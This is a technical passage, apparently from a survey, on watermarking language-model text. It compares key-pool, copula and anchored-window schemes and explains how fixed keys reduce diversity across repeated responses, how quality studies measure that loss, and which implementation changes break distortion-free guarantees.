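The detector has no record of which key produced each token, so it scores the token under both keys and adds the scores with weights 1 − λ and λ. The right key gets weight 1 − λ with probability 1 − λ, and weight λ otherwise, so its average weight is κ = (1 − λ)² + λ². If the right key raises a token's expected score by μ, the weighted sum therefore rises by κμ on average. On unmarked text, the standard deviation of the sum is √κ times that of a single score. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore multiplied by √κ, and the detector needs 1/κ times as much text, which is 22% more at λ = 0.1 and twice as much at λ = 0.5. The beta-watermark trades diversity for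 detection at the same rate, since halving the extra agreement doubles the text needed.

In the vLLM tests in *SOLO*, an even split between the keys gave a majority-vote accuracy of 91.9% on mathematics problems answered in JSON, compared with 92.8% without a watermark and 88.3% with a single key. On short trivia answers, the AUROC of the vote share rose from 50% with one key to 76% with the even split, still below the 83% without a watermark. All ten answers were still identical for 59% of these questions, compared with 36% without a watermark. When answers are short, the random choice of key has few chances to make the responses differ.

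The second key also lets the software use the same window twice within a response, once with each key, so it doesn't have to switch the watermark off until the window occurs a third time.

### Mixing keyed numbers with private noise

Blending the key's random number with fresh noise at every token restores diversity with a smaller loss of detection power. This method, the Gaussian copula, comes from *AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026), a project in which AI agents proposed and tested more than 50 distortion-free watermarks.

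The software first converts the key's number R for each token, which is uniform between 0 and 1, into a value G from the standard normal distribution. It draws a private value η from the same distribution using true randomness, and computes

ρG + √(1 − ρ²) η.

The squares of the two weights sum to one, so the result is again a standard normal value. The software converts it back to a number between 0 and 1 and applies Gumbel-max sampling as usual. The blended number is uniform for any ρ, so the proof for Gumbel-max still holds. The key fully determines the blended number at ρ = 1 and has no influence on it at ρ = 0. The detector can't recover the private noise, so it scores only the numbers generated from the key.

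For the same diversity, blending weakens detection less than choosing between keys does. Suppose two tokens are equally likely. Under the copula, two responses with the same window get the same token with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ²)/π. At ρ = 0.84 this is 75%, the same as with two keys at λ = 0.5. The copula's signal falls roughly in proportion to ρ, so detection needs about 1.4 times as much text as with plain Gumbel-max, compared with twice as much for the two-key method.

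Measurements on real text show the same pattern. In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) compared TextSeal with a successor, also called TextSeal2, that uses the copula. They compared detection at equal diversity, measured by Self-BLEU, the word overlap among responses to the same prompt. The models answered questions from ELI5, which asks for plain-language explanations, and the detector's false-positive rate was 0.1%. On 100-token answers, TextSeal2's detection rate was higher than TextSeal's by 10 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B, 22 with Qwen3.5-9B and 8 with Qwen3.5-27B. AutoMark's original copula stayed within 3 points of TextSeal2 throughout, so the gain comes from the blending, not from other changes in the code.

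TextSeal2 still has two keys, but now the purpose is to let Meta publish one of them so that anyone can run a weaker test, while the full test uses both. It adds the keys' normal values, divides by √2, and treats the result as a single key. At ρ = 0.9, the public key alone detected 27% of 100-token answers and 67% of 200-token answers. Merging four keys instead of two did not weaken the full test. The extra keys don't add diversity, which comes entirely from the private noise.

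### Setting a budget for the key

The strength settings λ and ρ don't directly show how much of the model's sampling freedom a watermark removes. OpenAI's textGrain sets that amount explicitly by measuring the freedom as entropy and using the key to remove a chosen fraction of it. textGrain's first author, Xiang Li, told 樊 that a designer has to control how much sampling freedom remains under a fixed key.

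Entropy is a natural unit for this budget because it also limits detection. Suppose an ideal detector knows the model's probabilities. For each token, it can compare the probability under the key with the probability under the model, and the logarithm of this ratio measures the evidence for the watermark. Averaged over tokens and keys, the evidence equals

H(p) − E_k[H(F(p, k))],

where H is entropy. This is the model's entropy minus what remains once the key is fixed, so it is exactly the entropy that the key removes. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermark can exceed this limit. If a model has one bit of entropy per token and the key removes half, each token supplies at most half a bit. A false-positive rate of 0.1% takes about ten bits, so even an ideal detector would need roughly 20 tokens.

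The copula can be tuned to a similar limit on how much entropy it removes. A ρ of about 0.64, 0.81 or 0.93 removes about 30%, 50% or 70% of the entropy, respectively, across a range of distributions over many tokens. textGrain instead solves an optimisation problem at every token to decide how the key should shift the probabilities. This took 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in Meta's version of the method and 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in a minimal version.

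The extra computation gained little in Meta's tests. At equal diversity, TextSeal2 and AutoMark's copula each detected 91% of 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 89% for textGrain, 89% for SynthID-Text and 81% for TextSeal. The top four results are too close to rank. On 100-token answers, TextSeal2 was 11 points ahead of textGrain with Llama-3.1-8B and 5 points behind with Qwen3.5-27B. Meta wrote its own version of textGrain because OpenAI's code was not public, so OpenAI's deployed settings might perform differently.

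All these methods leave some shared randomness, as does GumbelSoft, which replaces the final step of Gumbel-max with a random draw. But GumbelSoft did not reduce detection in *SOLO*'s tests on mathematics in JSON, where 53.5% of its responses were detected, compared with 51.6% for ordinary Gumbel-max with one key. However, its average over keys no longer equals the model's distribution.

### Drawing a key from a pool

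A provider can also keep each choice fully dependent on a key but change the key between responses. If the software draws each response's key at random from a pool of L keys, two responses share a key with probability 1/L. *SOLO* tested a pool of 16. A single key inflated agreement on trivia questions by 85%, so the expected inflation with the pool was one sixteenth of that, or about 5.3%. The measured inflation was 4.8%. Majority-vote accuracy was still 1.6 points below the unwatermarked level with the pool, compared with 6.1 points below with the single key.

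Mistral published Keyrings in December 2026, together with machine-checked proofs of its guarantees. It uses a pool of L keyrings, each a set of m keys, and secretly draws one keyring for each request. Mistral tried 1, 4, 16 and 64 keyrings of eight keys each. With 64 keyrings, at least two of ten separate requests share one about 52% of the time. This does little harm to voting, because any given pair shares a keyring only 1.6% of the time, and ten votes are still worth at least 8.8 independent ones. A program that gets all ten responses from a single request would not benefit if they all used the same keyring.

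A random pool is practical because the servers don't need to keep a record of earlier requests. When a user asks the chatbot to regenerate an answer, it will usually use a new keyring, even if a different machine handles the second request.

The keyring that produced a text is unknown at detection. If the detector tests 64 keyrings separately and holds the overall false-positive rate at 0.1%, the threshold rises from 3.09 to 4.16 standard deviations. Marked texts must then be about 80% longer for the detector to catch half of them. Mistral partly compensates with a stronger detector, TextOrca, which also found more watermarks than Meta's own detector in the same TextSeal outputs.

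Mistral reports detecting 91% to 95% of 256-token responses watermarked with Keyrings, with or without an added copula, at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. This was a higher detection rate than for SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 at the same loss of diversity, an increase of 3.3 in Self-BLEU. Keyrings still did better than TextSeal2 when Mistral scored both with TextOrca, so the detector alone doesn't explain the difference. But Mistral was testing its own watermark, as Meta was with TextSeal2, and each company chose the texts and settings for its tests.

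### A separate key for every response

Drawing keys without repetition eliminates the remaining overlap. If a user requests ten responses and the provider has ten keys, each response can use a different key. The random numbers are then independent, and the multi-response guarantee holds for that request.

With ten keys, the detector must run ten tests. To hold the overall false-positive rate at 1%, each test must have a rate of about 0.1%, which raises the critical score from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations. Catching half of all marked texts then takes about 76% more text than with one key. The amount of text needed grows slowly as more keys are added. A hundred keys would raise the critical score to 3.72 and the text needed to about 2.6 times the single-key amount.

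*SOLO* measured the loss in detection with Qwen2.5-7B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, answered in JSON. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found 51.6% of the responses when they all shared a single key, but only 33.1% when each had its own. Because these responses are short and fairly predictable, many scored near the detection threshold, where raising it slightly matters most. On the harder problems of MATH-500, with the same model and format, the detection rate fell from 83.4% to 71.3%.

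### A record of windows across a request

The detector can use a single key if the software records used windows across all the responses to a request. This is Hu and colleagues' masking across responses, with the record reset for every request. In a JSON answer, the fixed field name can produce the same window in all ten responses, but the key then determines the answer in only one of them.

The multi-response guarantee holds exactly for the request, but a window used in one response can't carry the watermark in the others. On GSM8K in JSON, only 53% of the scored positions in a response carried the watermark. The detector also scores the unmarked positions because it is given only one response, which doesn't show which windows the others had used. It found 28.6% of the responses, fewer than with separate keys, even though it had only one key to test.

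Within a single response, masking can still get some watermark signal from a repeated window. Gumbel-max sampling can be described as a set of random alarms, where the first to go off picks the token. Each alarm goes off at a constant average rate, so having waited doesn't make it more likely to go off soon, and the remaining waiting times of the other alarms behave like new random times. When a window repeats, AutoMark's ResidualRace therefore continues from these remaining times instead of drawing new random numbers, which keeps the per-response guarantee.

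This helps most in long reasoning. Sander and colleagues generated reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens with three-token windows. The window repeated an earlier one at 16% of positions on ELI5 and 34% on the coding benchmark MBPP. These rates weaken the original TextSeal paper's argument that repeats are rare. Continuing the race instead of masking raised detection by 3.8 points at 256 tokens on ELI5 and by 7.6 points at 512 tokens on MBPP.

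### SOLO's anchored contexts

*SOLO* keeps the record of windows for each request but changes what counts as a window, so that responses to the same prompt produce the same window less often. Its method, also called SOLO, seeds each choice with the last two tokens and two "anchor" tokens from further back. One anchor comes from the ten tokens before the last two, and the other from the twenty tokens before those ten. Two responses that both contain "The answer is" usually have different reasoning before that phrase, so their anchors differ and both can use the key.

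SOLO gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed hash number and picks the token with the lowest number in each stretch of text as an anchor. When the stretch moves along by one place, the anchor usually stays the same. Choosing tokens at fixed distances, such as 10 and 30 places back, would be simpler, but inserting one word would shift all the later tokens by one place and change the anchors at many positions. One insertion or deletion spoiled 5.9 positions on average with SOLO, compared with 4.4 for ordinary four-token windows and 27.0 for anchors at fixed distances.

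On GSM8K in JSON, the anchors raised the share of marked positions from 53% to 68% and detection from 28.6% to 37.1%. That is better than the 33.1% for separate keys but far below the 51.6% for a single shared key. In general, a shared record detected more than separate keys once it left between 60% and 65% of positions marked. Across 26 combinations of model, task and format, SOLO detected significantly more responses than separate keys in 21, and more than the ordinary record in 20. Majority-vote accuracy on trivia questions stayed within 0.4 points of the unwatermarked level on average.

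The comparison favours SOLO somewhat, because the competing methods all used four-token windows. On the same task, an ordinary record with eight-token windows detected 39.9% of unedited responses, more than SOLO did. But after random insertions and deletions affecting 10% of tokens, it detected only 11.7%, compared with 17.6% for SOLO and 13.6% for separate keys. SOLO's main advantage is therefore that it gets most of the benefit of long windows with a less fragile watermark.

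The guarantee covers only the responses to one request. If a program sends the same prompt in ten separate requests, each request starts with an empty record and uses the same key, so all ten answers can be identical. A user who regenerates an answer can also get the same one again, unless the provider keeps the record for the whole conversation.

### The methods compared

The column on shared randomness gives κ, the probability that two responses with the same window get the same random numbers. For methods that mix in true randomness, it gives the κ that would have the same effect on how often the two responses agree when choosing between two equally likely tokens. The guarantees assume masking within each response.

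| Method | Guarantee | Shared randomness left | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed key | Per-response | 1 | None (51.6% detected on GSM8K in JSON) |
| Beta-watermark | Per-response | (1 − 2β)², or 0.36 at β = 0.2 | Detection falls from 94.7% to 71.1% at β = 0.2, in a separate test |
| Two keys | Per-response | λ² + (1 − λ)², or 0.82 at λ = 0.1 and 0.5 at λ = 0.5 | 22% more text at λ = 0.1, twice as much at λ = 0.5 |
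| Gaussian copula | Per-response | 0.5 at ρ = 0.84 | About 1.4 times as much text at ρ = 0.84 |
| Random key from a pool of L | Per-response | 1/L | L tests (29.1% detected with 16 keys) |
| Separate key per response | Multi-response, within a request | 0 | One test per key (33.1% detected with ten keys) |
| Shared record of windows | Multi-response, within a request | 0 | 47% of positions unmarked (28.6% detected) |
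| SOLO | Multi-response, within a request | 0 | 32% of positions unmarked (37.1% detected) |

Keyrings belongs with the random pools. Its detection rate of 91% to 95% isn't comparable with the percentages in the table because it was measured on longer texts, with a different detector and at a stricter false-positive rate.

### Quality, diversity and detection

*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes the common cause of these losses in detection by treating watermark design as an optimisation problem. The key gives every token a score, and the designer tries to maximise the chosen tokens' scores while limiting how much the model's distribution is distorted. The limit can apply to the distribution under each key, or only to the average over keys.

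Red-green lists are the best solution when the limit on distortion applies under each key. Gumbel-max is the best solution when only the average over keys has to match the model exactly, the scores follow a Gumbel distribution and the detector adds them up. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that optimal watermarks with a limit only on the average are always deterministic under a fixed key. Letting the key make the choice increases the score, so such a limit gives no reason to leave any randomness. The identical answers from Gumbel-max are therefore an expected result of maximising detection under the usual definition of "distortion-free".

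In one experiment, several watermarks were adjusted until the detector caught 95% of 200-token answers from Llama-3.1-8B at a 1% false-positive rate. Diversity was measured by Self-BLEU over 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, and quality by perplexity. At this detection rate, watermarks with better quality tended to produce less diverse answers. Gumbel-max and a related scheme that limits only the average perplexity had the best quality and the least diverse answers.

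This result is a correlation among particular watermarks, and perplexity is only a rough measure of quality. The theory also considers one token at a time, so it doesn't cover a record of windows or separate keys for each response. Still, the methods above fit the pattern. The copula and the two-key method increase diversity without changing the average distribution, but their watermarks are harder to detect in a text of the same length. GumbelSoft increases diversity and keeps its detection power, but it changes the average distribution.

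Longer texts ease the trade-off between diversity and detection because they give the detector more evidence. Using a detector that gives more weight to high-entropy tokens, TextSeal2 detected 78% of 100-token answers and 97% of 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B. A provider can therefore add a good deal of private noise to essays and reports and still detect them.

Shared randomness harms short structured answers most, and these answers also have the least text in which to detect a watermark. When Qwen2.5-7B answered trivia questions in JSON, the watermark was detectable in only 20.8% of responses even with a single fixed key, and in 13.1% with SOLO. Leaving such answers unwatermarked would sacrifice little detection and make them fully independent.

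## What tests of text quality show and what they miss

Providers that leave shared randomness in their watermarks can cite tests in which users and raters noticed no loss of quality. Most of these tests compare one watermarked response to a prompt with one unwatermarked response, so they provide evidence about the per-response guarantee. Testing the multi-response guarantee requires several responses to the same prompt under the same key, which few evaluations collect. *NoveltyBench* (2025) examined 67 benchmark papers from two recent machine learning conferences and found that over 90% evaluated models on a single or best response.

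The per-response guarantee holds on average over keys, but a deployed watermark may use only one key. A test with one response per prompt can still roughly check the guarantee, because different prompts lead to different context windows. A key that makes "grey" more likely after one phrase may make "overcast" more likely after another, and these biases largely cancel over thousands of varied responses. But such a test can't show whether two responses to the same prompt would have been alike.

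### Google's experiment with Gemini users

Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. They compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. As a share of all ratings, thumbs-up was 0.01% higher with the watermark and thumbs-down was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, as both were well within the 95% confidence intervals.

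The account of the experiment omits the underlying rates, the width of the intervals and the number of ratings, which together determine how large a loss could have gone unnoticed. Suppose users rated 1% of responses and 80% of the ratings were positive. Each model would then have about 100,000 ratings, and the interval would extend about 0.35 percentage points either side of the measured difference. Even an interval that wide would rule out a large drop in average satisfaction.

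The experiment is good evidence that the watermark works as intended in a real product, where a programming error could have broken a guarantee that holds in theory. It provides little evidence about retries, because a user who likes the first answer gives it a thumbs-up whether or not a second attempt would have produced the same text. Repetition could lower the ratings only if users asked again and then rated the result, and Dathathri and colleagues don't report those ratings separately.

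They also ran a smaller study and published the responses and ratings, so other researchers can check it. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B-IT, an open Google model, to 3,000 questions from ELI5. They judged grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality, and showed no significant preference on any of them, with or without ties. This doesn't prove that the answers were equally good, because even if raters had never declared a tie, 3,000 comparisons would leave a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points on the share preferring the watermarked answer.

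### TextSeal's 6,000 comparisons

Sander and colleagues dealt with this problem by testing for equivalence. They collected 6,000 pairs of answers, 2,000 in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three annotators with native-level fluency judged each pair without knowing which answer carried the watermark, and the majority decided. If all three disagreed, the pair counted as a tie.

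Ties made up 79% of the results. Of the remaining 1,263 pairs, the watermarked answer won 643 (50.9%) and the unwatermarked one won 620. Across all 6,000 pairs, the watermarked answers had a net lead of 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.6 to +1.4. The researchers had decided to treat any difference within 5 points either way as equivalent. That margin is generous, but the overall result doesn't depend on it because the interval is much narrower.

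Equivalence also held in four of the five languages. It narrowly failed in Arabic (p = 0.06), where the watermarked answers won 201 pairs and lost 181, because the data could not quite exclude a lead of more than 5 points in their favour. The watermarked answers did worst in English, with 124 wins and 146 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Automatic measurements on the same kinds of questions, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, were also mostly reassuring. Refusals and answers in the wrong script were slightly more common with the watermark, but not significantly so. But the model's reasoning before it answered averaged 240 tokens with the watermark and 207 without. Sander and colleagues attribute this to sampling variance, yet the reasoning was longer in all five languages, and by 28% in Arabic and Hindi. For a gap of 33 tokens to lie within two standard errors,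 the lengths would need a standard deviation of about 900 tokens, more than four times the average. A few very long responses could produce that much variation. Repetition loops could too, since the main TextSeal evaluations left masking off, and readers who compare only the final answers would not see either problem.

### Twelve benchmarks and a missing import

Sander and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5-27B on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, code, knowledge and common sense. At a temperature of 0.6, average accuracy was 70.6% both with and without the watermark. At a temperature of 1, it was 69.1% with the watermark and 69.3% without it. Accuracy did drop with the watermark on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, but this is not visible in the averages.

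| Temperature | HumanEval, unwatermarked | HumanEval, TextSeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| 1.0 | 98.2% | 94.5% |

The accompanying text describes a drop of 1 to 2 points on the code benchmarks, but the drop on HumanEval is 3.7 points at both temperatures, which is six of the benchmark's 164 problems. In every case where the watermarked program failed and the unwatermarked one passed, the model had written a correct function that used Python's "List" annotation but left out the line that imports it.

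This looks more like the effect of a particular key than a general loss of ability. Answers that contain code tend to open the code block with the same formatting, so the three-token window may be nearly identical across answers when the model chooses between starting with an import line and starting with the function. One set of random numbers could then determine that choice for many problems. The earlier test with five keys fits this explanation, because average accuracy without masking stayed close to the unwatermarked level but varied noticeably from key to key.

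However, a provider can't deploy the average of five keys. Programmers using a model with an unlucky key would see the same omission repeatedly, even though the watermark would still satisfy the per-token guarantee. A benchmark run under a single key tests only that key, so a provider would have to repeat it with the key it uses.

### Sending the same prompt 1,000 times

UWBench, a benchmark by Wu, Cui and colleagues, includes both kinds of test. In the first, a watermarked model translates or summarises 1,000 texts once each, and the researchers compare its average score with the unwatermarked model's. In the second, the watermarked model responds 1,000 times to each of only ten prompts under a fixed key. The researchers then measure the gap between watermarked and unwatermarked scores as in the earlier test with 100 responses per prompt, again using two unwatermarked runs as the baseline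 for sampling noise.

The table gives the BLEU scores for translation. The Gumbel-max and inverse transform versions draw on a stored list of random numbers.

| Watermark | BLEU, one response per prompt | BLEU gap, 1,000 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.17 | 0.12 |
| Permute-reweight | 20.55 | 1.90 |
| SynthID-Text | 20.41 | 2.53 |
| Gumbel-max | 20.49 | 2.41 |
| Inverse transform | 17.99 | 5.07 |
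| Red-green, bonus of 0.5 | 20.62 | 0.52 |
| Red-green, bonus of 2 | 17.94 | 2.00 |

SynthID-Text easily passes the first test but has a larger gap in the second than the strong red-green watermark does. The red-green watermark lowers the average score in the first test by about 2 points, so most of its gap is a real loss of quality. SynthID-Text doesn't lower the average, so its gap comes mainly from how much each prompt's result depends on the key.

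The gap also gives a rough idea of how much the watermarked responses vary. If all 1,000 responses to a prompt were copies, the gap should be about 22 times the noise level, by the reasoning used earlier for the test with 100 responses. It was 21 times for SynthID-Text's BLEU scores, but the other scores suggest more variety. Across all five scores, the 1,000 responses were equivalent to between 1 and 25 independent ones, though this estimate is very uncertain because the test used only ten prompts.

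The inverse transform watermark lost more than 2 points even with one response per prompt, a loss that the average over keys doesn't predict. A likely reason is that it takes its random numbers from the same stored list for every prompt, so the biases from a given key don't cancel across prompts as they do when each context window has its own numbers.

UWBench's summary score makes these problems hard to see. It weights the first test at 60% and the second at 40%. For the second test, it subtracts the sampling noise from each gap and divides the remainder by the unwatermarked score. As a result, SynthID-Text's translation gap counts as only a 12% deviation, even though it is about 21 times the noise, and the method's overall "unbiasedness" score is about 96.5 out of 100.

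Self-BLEU measures repetition more directly. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text and Gumbel-max both made responses to the same prompt less diverse, though SynthID-Text preserved more diversity at the same detectability. Sander and colleagues computed Self-BLEU from two answers to each of 1,000 questions and concluded that watermarks of this kind trade "diversity, not quality" for detectability. That distinction makes sense for someone who reads one answer, but variety is part of the quality when someone wants five ideas for a title.

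Word overlap is still an imperfect measure of lost variety. Ten responses can contain differently worded reasoning and all end with the same wrong name, as in the voting experiments, while two useful recipes for the same dish will share many words.

### The same effect in image generation

The problem also affects image watermarks. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) tested four watermarks on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, with a fixed key. The researchers generated 60 images for each of 60 prompts and measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set. They also compared 10,000 watermarked images with 10,000 ordinary ones using FID, which measures the distance between two collections of images.

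| Watermark | Change in same-prompt diversity | FID from unwatermarked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.64 |
| Yossef and colleagues' method | −0.5% to −1.2% | 4.75 to 5.22 |
| Tree-Ring | +0.4% | 5.61 |
| Gaussian Shading | −9.1% | 5.42 |
| SEAL | −13.2% | 6.88 |

Gaussian Shading is the closest parallel to the text watermarks. Its guarantee covers a single image, but its images for a given prompt become less varied when the provider reuses the key. Tree-Ring leaves diversity unchanged, but its images as a whole differ more from ordinary ones than Gaussian Shading's do. Diversity and similarity to ordinary images therefore need to be measured separately.

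The new method preserves diversity because it generates 8, 16 or 32 complete images with true randomness and uses the key only to choose among them. This multiplies the computation and limits detection. Yossef and colleagues prove that when the software selects one of N independent candidates, the detection rate for a single image is at most N times the false-positive rate. With eight candidates and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector can identify at most 8% of watermarked images when it tests them one at a time, so the method relies on testing batches from the same source. A text provider could run both tests under its actual key, though the percentages don't carry over to text.

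### The dispute over Claude

Google DeepMind (2024) said its text watermark did not compromise quality, accuracy, creativity or speed. When Anthropic announced a version of it for Claude in August 2026, it also said that watermarking "does not impact the quality of Claude's output". Anthropic cited Google's live experiment and side-by-side study, and internal tests that found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. The announcement doesn't describe how the internal tests measured creativity, or whether they compared several responses to the same prompt.

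Some critics objected to any interference with word choice. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber rejected the idea that a watermark made through word choice could leave quality unchanged. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All About Writing* criticized Anthropic's example, which treats "overcast" and "grey" as interchangeable, though to a writer they aren't. But a language model without a watermark also chooses between them at random, and a watermark with the per-token guarantee leaves the odds unchanged on average over keys. The complaint is a fair criticism of random sampling, but it applies equally to unmarked text.

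Keyvan (2026) raised a stronger objection in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, quoting the supplement to Google's own paper. According to the quoted passages, responses to the same prompt are more similar with the watermark than without it. The passages add that this could be a problem where diversity matters, and could lower the quality of a system that generates many responses and keeps the best. The main paper also acknowledges "some reduction to inter-response diversity". The human studies that Anthropic cited tested individual responses, so they don't contradict the supplement.

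Replacing one set of random numbers with another can make responses more similar if the new numbers repeat. Keyvan therefore goes too far in one respect, arguing that the responses would not have become more similar if Google had only made such a replacement. The software developer Daniel Jalkut, arguing the opposing side, also overlooks repetition. By Keyvan's account, he compared watermarking to reversing the digits of each random number, which leaves it just as random. That is true of a fresh number, but a repeated number gives the same result each time its digits are reversed.

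Neither side's informal tests settle the size of the effect. Keyvan describes one by Natzir Turrado, a technical consultant, who reproduced SynthID-Text on an open model and asked it five times to describe a memorable trip to a coastal town. Four of the five watermarked answers opened almost identically, while the unwatermarked answers were more varied. One would expect this pattern from the supplement, but five answers to one prompt could easily differ by chance. On the other side, *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* describes an online quiz that Goedecke built, with three responses to each question, one of them watermarked with SynthID-Text. Readers could not pick out the watermarked response. Because each question had only one, the quiz could not show whether watermarked responses to the same question resemble each other.

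Anthropic says that the watermark has a negligible effect on code because it affects arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments. The HumanEval failures came from a different watermark, but they qualify this claim because they show that a model can give several options substantial probability even when the choice between them determines whether a program runs.

### Dice rolls from the digits of pi

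In Anthropic's Monopoly comparison, the digits of pi are a harmless substitute for a die because each game starts at a randomly chosen digit and each roll uses the next digit along. If the players choose among the first ten million digits, the chance that two games start at the same place is one in ten million.

A scheme with a fixed key and a short context window has neither feature. It uses the same key for every response, and its random numbers depend on the last few tokens, not on the position in the text.

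In a closer comparison, the players would own one book of rolls and look up each roll under the last four squares they had landed on. Every game begins on the same square, so each would open with the same roll. Any two games that passed through the same four squares in the same order would also take the same next roll. Someone watching a single game would see nothing odd, and the rolls would be fair when averaged over all the books the players might have bought. But a player who asked for a rematch would face the same opening again.

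For SynthID-Text, this version is slightly exaggerated. Tournament sampling draws its candidates truly at random, so the book would strongly influence each roll but not fully determine it. Masking would stop the players from using the same entry twice in one game, but not from using it again in the next game.

Whether Anthropic's comparison fits Claude depends on settings that are missing from its announcement. Anthropic says there that the choice depends on the key and "a few words that come before", but gives no window length, masking rule or schedule for changing keys. If Anthropic draws a fresh key for each response from a large pool, as Mistral's Keyrings does, the comparison to a random starting digit is reasonable. If it uses one key throughout, the comparison is accurate only for a single response, not for repeated ones.

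Anthropic says Claude won't always lean towards "overcast" or "grey", because the choice depends on the words before it. The same condition applies to this assurance. It is correct across different sentences, but a fixed key would favour the same option after the same few words in every conversation with every user.

### What a user would notice on pressing "retry"

Pressing "retry" sends the same prompt again, so with a fixed key the new answer starts from the same random numbers. Suppose the opening sentence contains ten choices between two equally likely words. Gumbel-max would always repeat that sentence, while ordinary sampling rarely would. A 30-layer tournament would make each choice the same way at least about nine times in ten, so it would repeat the whole sentence at least 35% of the time.

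Once the responses differ by a word, they usually stay different until a common phrase makes them match again. The user would therefore mostly notice a familiar opening in a long answer, but a short answer, such as a new ending for a sentence, may repeat in full. Asking for something different should work better than pressing "retry", because the new instruction changes the model's probabilities even where the random numbers repeat.

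The user would not notice anything wrong with the first answer, and could not tell from the retries alone that the watermark caused the repetition, because models also repeat themselves without one. Sander and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has already left modern reasoning models with little entropy, which limits how much diversity a watermark can remove. They add that nobody has yet measured this across model families.

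A provider could measure the effect on users directly by randomly assigning whole conversations to watermarked and unwatermarked models, as Google did with individual queries. It could then count how often users press "retry" a second or third time, which would show whether they find the new answers too similar to the old ones.

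## Settings and code changes that break the proof

The guarantee of a distortion-free watermark holds only if the software picks tokens by exactly the rule in the theorem, using numbers that are uniform and independent. Engineers may change a parameter to strengthen the signal, add randomness to restore variety, speed up generation, or use a low-quality random number generator. Some of these changes shift the token probabilities averaged over keys, which breaks the per-token guarantee and also the per-response and multi-response guarantees that include it. Other changes keep the average correct and only make the watermark harder to detect.

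### A third competitor in the tournament

The SynthID-Text theorem covers only matches between exactly two candidates. The algorithm that Dathathri and colleagues published takes the number of candidates per match as a parameter, so setting it to any value other than two loses the guarantee.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the tournament has one layer with scores of 0 or 1. If the two tokens have the same score, the software picks a candidate at random, so the likelier token keeps its probability of 0.9. If their scores differ, the token that scores 1 wins unless every candidate is the other token.

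| Token that scores 1 | Share of keys | Likelier token wins, two competitors | Likelier token wins, three competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the likelier | 1/4 | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 |
| Only the other | 1/4 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| Average over keys | | 0.9 | 0.882 |

With two competitors, a favourable key adds 0.09 to the likelier token's probability and an unfavourable one subtracts 0.09. With three, the gain is 0.099 and the loss 0.171, so they no longer cancel. The rarer token now comes up 11.8% of the time instead of 10%. A second layer with three competitors lowers the likelier token's average probability further, to about 0.867. The red-green watermark also lowered this probability, from 0.9 to about 0.85 in the earlier example.

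Dathathri and colleagues offer this setting, which they call distortionary, for cases where detection matters more than quality. In their tests it gave a better trade-off between detection and quality than a red-green watermark. Gemini uses the non-distortionary version, but the name SynthID-Text covers both, so if a company says only that it uses SynthID-Text, its text may lack even the per-token guarantee.

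### Extra randomness in the wrong place

GumbelSoft and the rule that Verma and colleagues used for best-of-n selection both end Gumbel-max with a random draw, which gives up the per-token guarantee. The size of the shift depends on how the draw works. In the earlier description of Gumbel-max as a set of alarms, token v's alarm goes off at time Z_v and the earliest one wins. A simple softened rule instead gives each token a probability proportional to 1/Z_v, so that the earliest alarm usually wins but not always. For two tokens, let r be the likelier token's probability divided by the other's. Its average probability over keys is then

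r(r − 1 − ln r)/(r − 1)².

A token with probability 0.9 has r = 9 and comes up only 81.6% of the time. The shift peaks at just under 0.09, when the more likely token has a probability of about 0.86. The keyed numbers already supply all the randomness needed to sample from the model's distribution. The second draw adds more, which flattens the distribution much as a higher temperature would. A designer can make the second draw less random by raising each 1/Z_v to a power. With a power of 1/0.3, the shift at 0.9 falls to about 0.01, but it reaches zero only when the rule becomes Gumbel-max again.

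Private randomness doesn't break the proof if the software adds it before the alarms start and the numbers stay uniform, as in the Gaussian copula. Sander and colleagues also prove this for a simpler method, which picks a dividing point a between 0 and 1. With probability a, the method rescales the keyed number to fit between 0 and a, and otherwise to fit between a and 1. The result is still uniform, so the theorem still applies, and the only effect is a weaker signal.

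Leaving some tokens unmarked is another way to restore variety. If a private coin toss decides which tokens to skip, the guarantee holds and the signal shrinks in proportion to the share skipped. Sander and colleagues show that the per-token guarantee breaks if the software instead skips the tokens that contribute least to detection. In this version, the software runs Gumbel-max, and if the winner's number R is below a threshold, it discards the result and draws again with true randomness. With a threshold of 0.5, token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.858 and 0.142.

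The likelier token is chosen less often than the model's probability for it because it can win with a low keyed number. About 46% of its wins fall below the threshold, compared with 0.1% of the other token's wins, and each redraw gives the other token a new chance. At the lower threshold of 0.1, the likelier token's probability is 0.893. Raising the threshold to the power of the winner's probability removes the bias, because every token then loses the same share of its wins. The original proof still holds if the decision to skip depends on a private coin or on the model's probabilities, but it doesn't cover a decision that depends on the keyed numbers.

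### Reusing numbers in speculative decoding

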